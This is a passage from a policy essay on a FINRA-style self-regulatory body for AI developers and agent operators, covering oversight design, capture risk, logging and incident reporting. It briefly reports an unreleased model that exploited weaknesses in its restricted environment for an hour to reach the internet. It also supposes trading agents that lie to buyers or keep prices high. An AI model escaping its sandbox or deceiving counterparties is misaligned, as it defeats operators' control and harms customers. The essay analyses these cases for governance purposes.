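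Thomas's plan for open-weight models is the most detailed. The supervisor would test them at public expense and keep a list of those it had cleared. A company deploying one in the United States would have to choose from the list and declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Thomas would also bar cloud companies from offering any version of a non-downloadable foreign model that the body had not certified.

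SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a different approach in June, a framework like the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses to supervise aviation. The FAA certifies new aircraft designs before airlines can fly them, so an AI regulator that closely followed this approach could block a model's release without waiting for a private body to act.

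Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency most of the advantages of an SRO, including industry funding and exemption from civil service pay scales. He doubts that Congress would, because he estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. But his plan also depends on Congress, which would have to make SRO membership compulsory and exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

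### Where things stood in December 2026

The government had not set up any of these bodies by December. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for leading developers, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord instead. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about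 ten people would monitor it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He also said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But under the steps he announced, each company checks itself with an auditor's help, and no company gets power over another. The audits might raise p, the chance of catching a breach, in the earlier condition for obedience, p × V > G. But a company that breaks its promises has only its reputation to lose, and it may not lose even that if the auditors' findings stay inside the company.

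Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the exchange's standards would require companies to undergo an annual independent examination and report publicly on their AI risk policies and safeguards. Because a stock exchange is already a supervised SRO, these standards would need the SEC's approval but no new law.

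However, companies can choose where to list their shares, unlike brokers, who have no alternative to FINRA. Only a handful of companies had listed on the Long-Term Stock Exchange by September 2025, according to investingLive's *The US is considering ending quarterly reporting requirements for listed firms* (2025). Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), so the new standards would bind it only if it also listed on the smaller exchange. Companies that already have good safeguards are the most likely to choose an exchange with strict AI rules.

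### Could a dozen companies capture their regulator?

FINRA has thousands of members, but a developers' body might have only a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas raised this objection himself and replied that the public and the supervisor could watch a dozen companies closely, whereas a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. Closer scrutiny would help when misconduct goes unnoticed, but the NASD knew about the missing quotes on Nasdaq and did nothing because its most powerful members profited from them.

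Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals inspected, since each rule burdens some companies more than others. Nasdaq's dealers were also rivals, but they put pressure on anyone who narrowed spreads. Rivalry helps when a lax rule favors one developer over another, but it helps less when strict tests would delay every member's releases, because all of them would gain from easier tests. The body would then have little reason to be strict without a threat of government action, as in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. The supervisor Thomas proposes could make that threat real, because it could demand a rule by a deadline, write one itself if the body's response was inadequate, and take action against members directly.

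Weak penalties would be another problem. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who thinks some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA labeled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. A fine that a large broker can ignore would matter even less to Google. Delaying a model's release would be a more serious penalty, because the developer could lose customers during the delay.

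Members could also gain influence by funding the organization. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose writing the standards without industry money and having developers pay for shared testing tools instead. Thomas's levy on computing power would spread the cost more widely than fees from developers, but some of the largest developers, including Google, also sell computing power.

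An independent majority on the board offers some protection. In Thomas's July design, a candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Congress would have to write such rules into law, because a self-regulatory organization might later try to drop them, as FINRA did in November when it asked the SEC to let it replace its public majority with an industry one.

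### Who could supervise it?

The SEC has supervised SROs since the 1930s, but Thomas argues that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. If so, it couldn't tell whether an SRO of AI developers had made its tests too easy, which would weaken the threat of government action.

Thomas would therefore build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. But the center has had trouble keeping a leader. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months, and that many thought the center had lost influence in disputes within the administration. Choosing the center over an experienced supervisor would provide AI experts but no experience as a regulator.

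The need for secrecy would make any supervisor's job harder. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testing a model might reveal a dangerous ability that the government wants to keep secret, and that a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies. FINRA's examinations have never produced such information. If the body had to hide its most important findings, outsiders could not check whether it had acted on them.

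The Constitution also limits how independent the body can be, because a government agency must control any private body that makes binding rules for others. Thomas accepts that the supervisor would have to approve every rule. But he values an SRO partly because the president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, could not remove its board. The Washington Legal Foundation attacks FINRA for much the same independence. Thomas would let the supervisor edit rules only on subjects listed in the law, and would require it to give reasons. One court accepted the horse racing law because Congress had let the government change the rules, so tight limits on that power could bring the constitutional problem back.

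A voluntary body would largely avoid this constitutional problem because no one would have to join. But if competitors agreed to hold back a model, they could violate antitrust law. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor an agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from developers that comply with the body's standards, which would give them a reason to take part.

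### Would it replace public law?

Some critics worry that lawmakers would create an SRO and do nothing more. Writing about the lessons of financial crises for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research organization, Graham Steele (2026) argues that SROs can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear path to a mandatory one.

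Thomas argues that an SRO could pass Congress, and he expects a bargain in which safety advocates get binding rules and developers get a federal law that overrides state AI laws. That bargain gives critics more reason to worry, because if the new body proved lenient, the public would have lost the state laws as well. Congress could reduce this risk by overriding state law only on the subjects the body covers and by leaving victims free to sue.

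Thomas doubts that lawsuits can prevent catastrophes, because a developer that caused one could never pay for all the damage and so has too little to fear from a court. This is a good argument for rules that apply before release, but it is much weaker for ordinary disputes between agents. If a buyer's servers never arrive, for example, a court could order the supplier to cover the loss.

The proposals also reflect their creators' view of which harms matter. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google would have the new body deal with threats to national security and public safety, and leave widely used AI products to existing laws, with some amendments. Those laws would normally cover an agent that cheats a customer. Google acknowledges that AI raises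 new questions about how to judge intent and assign responsibility, but it would not give them to the new body.

### What could a tested model change?

Suppose the supplier's agent in the server purchase runs on a model that tends to lie to close a sale. Hassabis wants tests for deception and for attempts to get around safety limits, so his standards body might catch the problem before release. The developer could then retrain the model, which would improve every agent that runs on it, including those whose operators don't belong to an SRO. Anthropic's experience with the business simulation described earlier suggests that changes in training can make agents more honest.

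But tests can miss behavior that appears only during a long task. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to work without access to the wider internet. It was told to post a result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its restricted environment until it could. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of such long tasks, and concluded that it had to monitor an agent across a whole task because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful. A negotiation lasting several days could create the same difficulty.

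Many failures come from the operator or the market instead of the model:

| What goes wrong | What a developers' body could do | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent lies because its model tends to deceive | Require tests and retraining | Compensation for the buyer |
| The agent lies because the supplier told it to | Require models to refuse such instructions | A penalty for the supplier |
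| The buyer's agent overspends because the buyer's software didn't pass on a new limit | Very little | A check on the limit before payment |
| Several suppliers' agents keep prices high | Test models together in simulated markets | Someone who can compare real prices |
| A supplier returns under a new name after expulsion | Make developers check who their customers are | A shared list of expelled operators |
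| An update makes many agents fail at once | Require tests and a quick way to undo the update | A way to pause the affected deals |

Thomas's rule for open-weight models comes closest to regulating operators. A supplier that ran its sales agent on a downloaded model would have to use one from the government's list and promise that it had not weakened the model's safeguards by retraining. But the supplier could follow this rule and still instruct the model to hide a shortage of servers.

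A body of operators could investigate that instruction, and FINRA is already moving in this direction. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI as they prepare for 2027. FINRA can examine a broker's use of an agent, whichever company trained the model, and punish the broker for breaking a rule. But it can't make the developer fix the model, and it has no power over a company that buys servers.

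### Which rules would connect developers and operators?

The published plans of Thomas, Google and Hassabis contain no rules for identifying individual agents or recording their deals. A developers' organization could add such rules without regulating the deals themselves.

The organization could start by requiring developers that host their own models to verify the identity of any customer whose agents make contracts, and to give each agent an ID that shows its operator and model version. These developers already have an account for each company that uses their models. Developers could also agree to close the accounts of operators that a separate conduct body had expelled. An expelled supplier would then lose access to leading models as well as to marketplaces, which would raise V in the condition for obedience.

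The supplier could still switch to an open-weight model, so the severity of the penalty would depend on how much better the closed models were for its work. A joint cutoff would also resemble the New York Stock Exchange's order to disconnect Harold Silver's telephone lines. The supplier should get notice of the charges, a hearing and an appeal to a government agency, for fairness and to reduce the risk of an antitrust suit.

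To help settle disputes, developers and firms that sell ready-made agents could build in a log of each offer, acceptance and payment, along with the spending limit and model version in force at the time. In the server purchase, the log would show when the buyer lowered its limit to $10,000 and whether its agent checked the limit again before closing the deal. The model version matters because, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, a certificate from a single test loses its value if the system later changes.

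The log should focus on actions, since a model's written reasoning can be misleading. The log would also contain trade secrets, such as the lowest price the supplier would accept, so each company could keep its own log and show only the relevant part to a dispute panel. A company might alter its log, but marketplaces could detect any change by keeping a digital fingerprint of each entry, which would not expose the contents. Marketplaces could refuse to admit agents running on open-weight models unless they kept logs in the standard form.

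Google's white paper calls for incident reporting by developers, and a similar rule for operators would help them find shared faults. Suppose an update makes a model misread the delivery date in one deal out of 1,000. An operator that makes 200 deals a month would see about one such mistake every five months and might dismiss it as bad luck. If 60 such operators used the same model and reported their mistakes to the conduct body, it would receive about 12 reports a month and could spot the pattern and ask the developer to investigate.

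Developers also need to warn the conduct body when they find a fault first, so that it could pause risky deals or require larger deposits until the developer fixed the fault. Operators and developers would both have reasons to stay quiet, since a report might expose an operator to a fine or a developer to a lawsuit. Lighter penalties for those who report promptly would help, and logs would make it easier to find unreported incidents.

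Congress would probably have to authorize these rules explicitly. Thomas designed his SRO to deal with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so a rule about recording ordinary purchases might fall outside its powers. Congress could let the developers' body require IDs, logs and incident reports but leave admission, fines and disputes to a body of operators. Developers would be poor judges of those disputes, because they may sell to both sides and would have reason to favor the larger customer.
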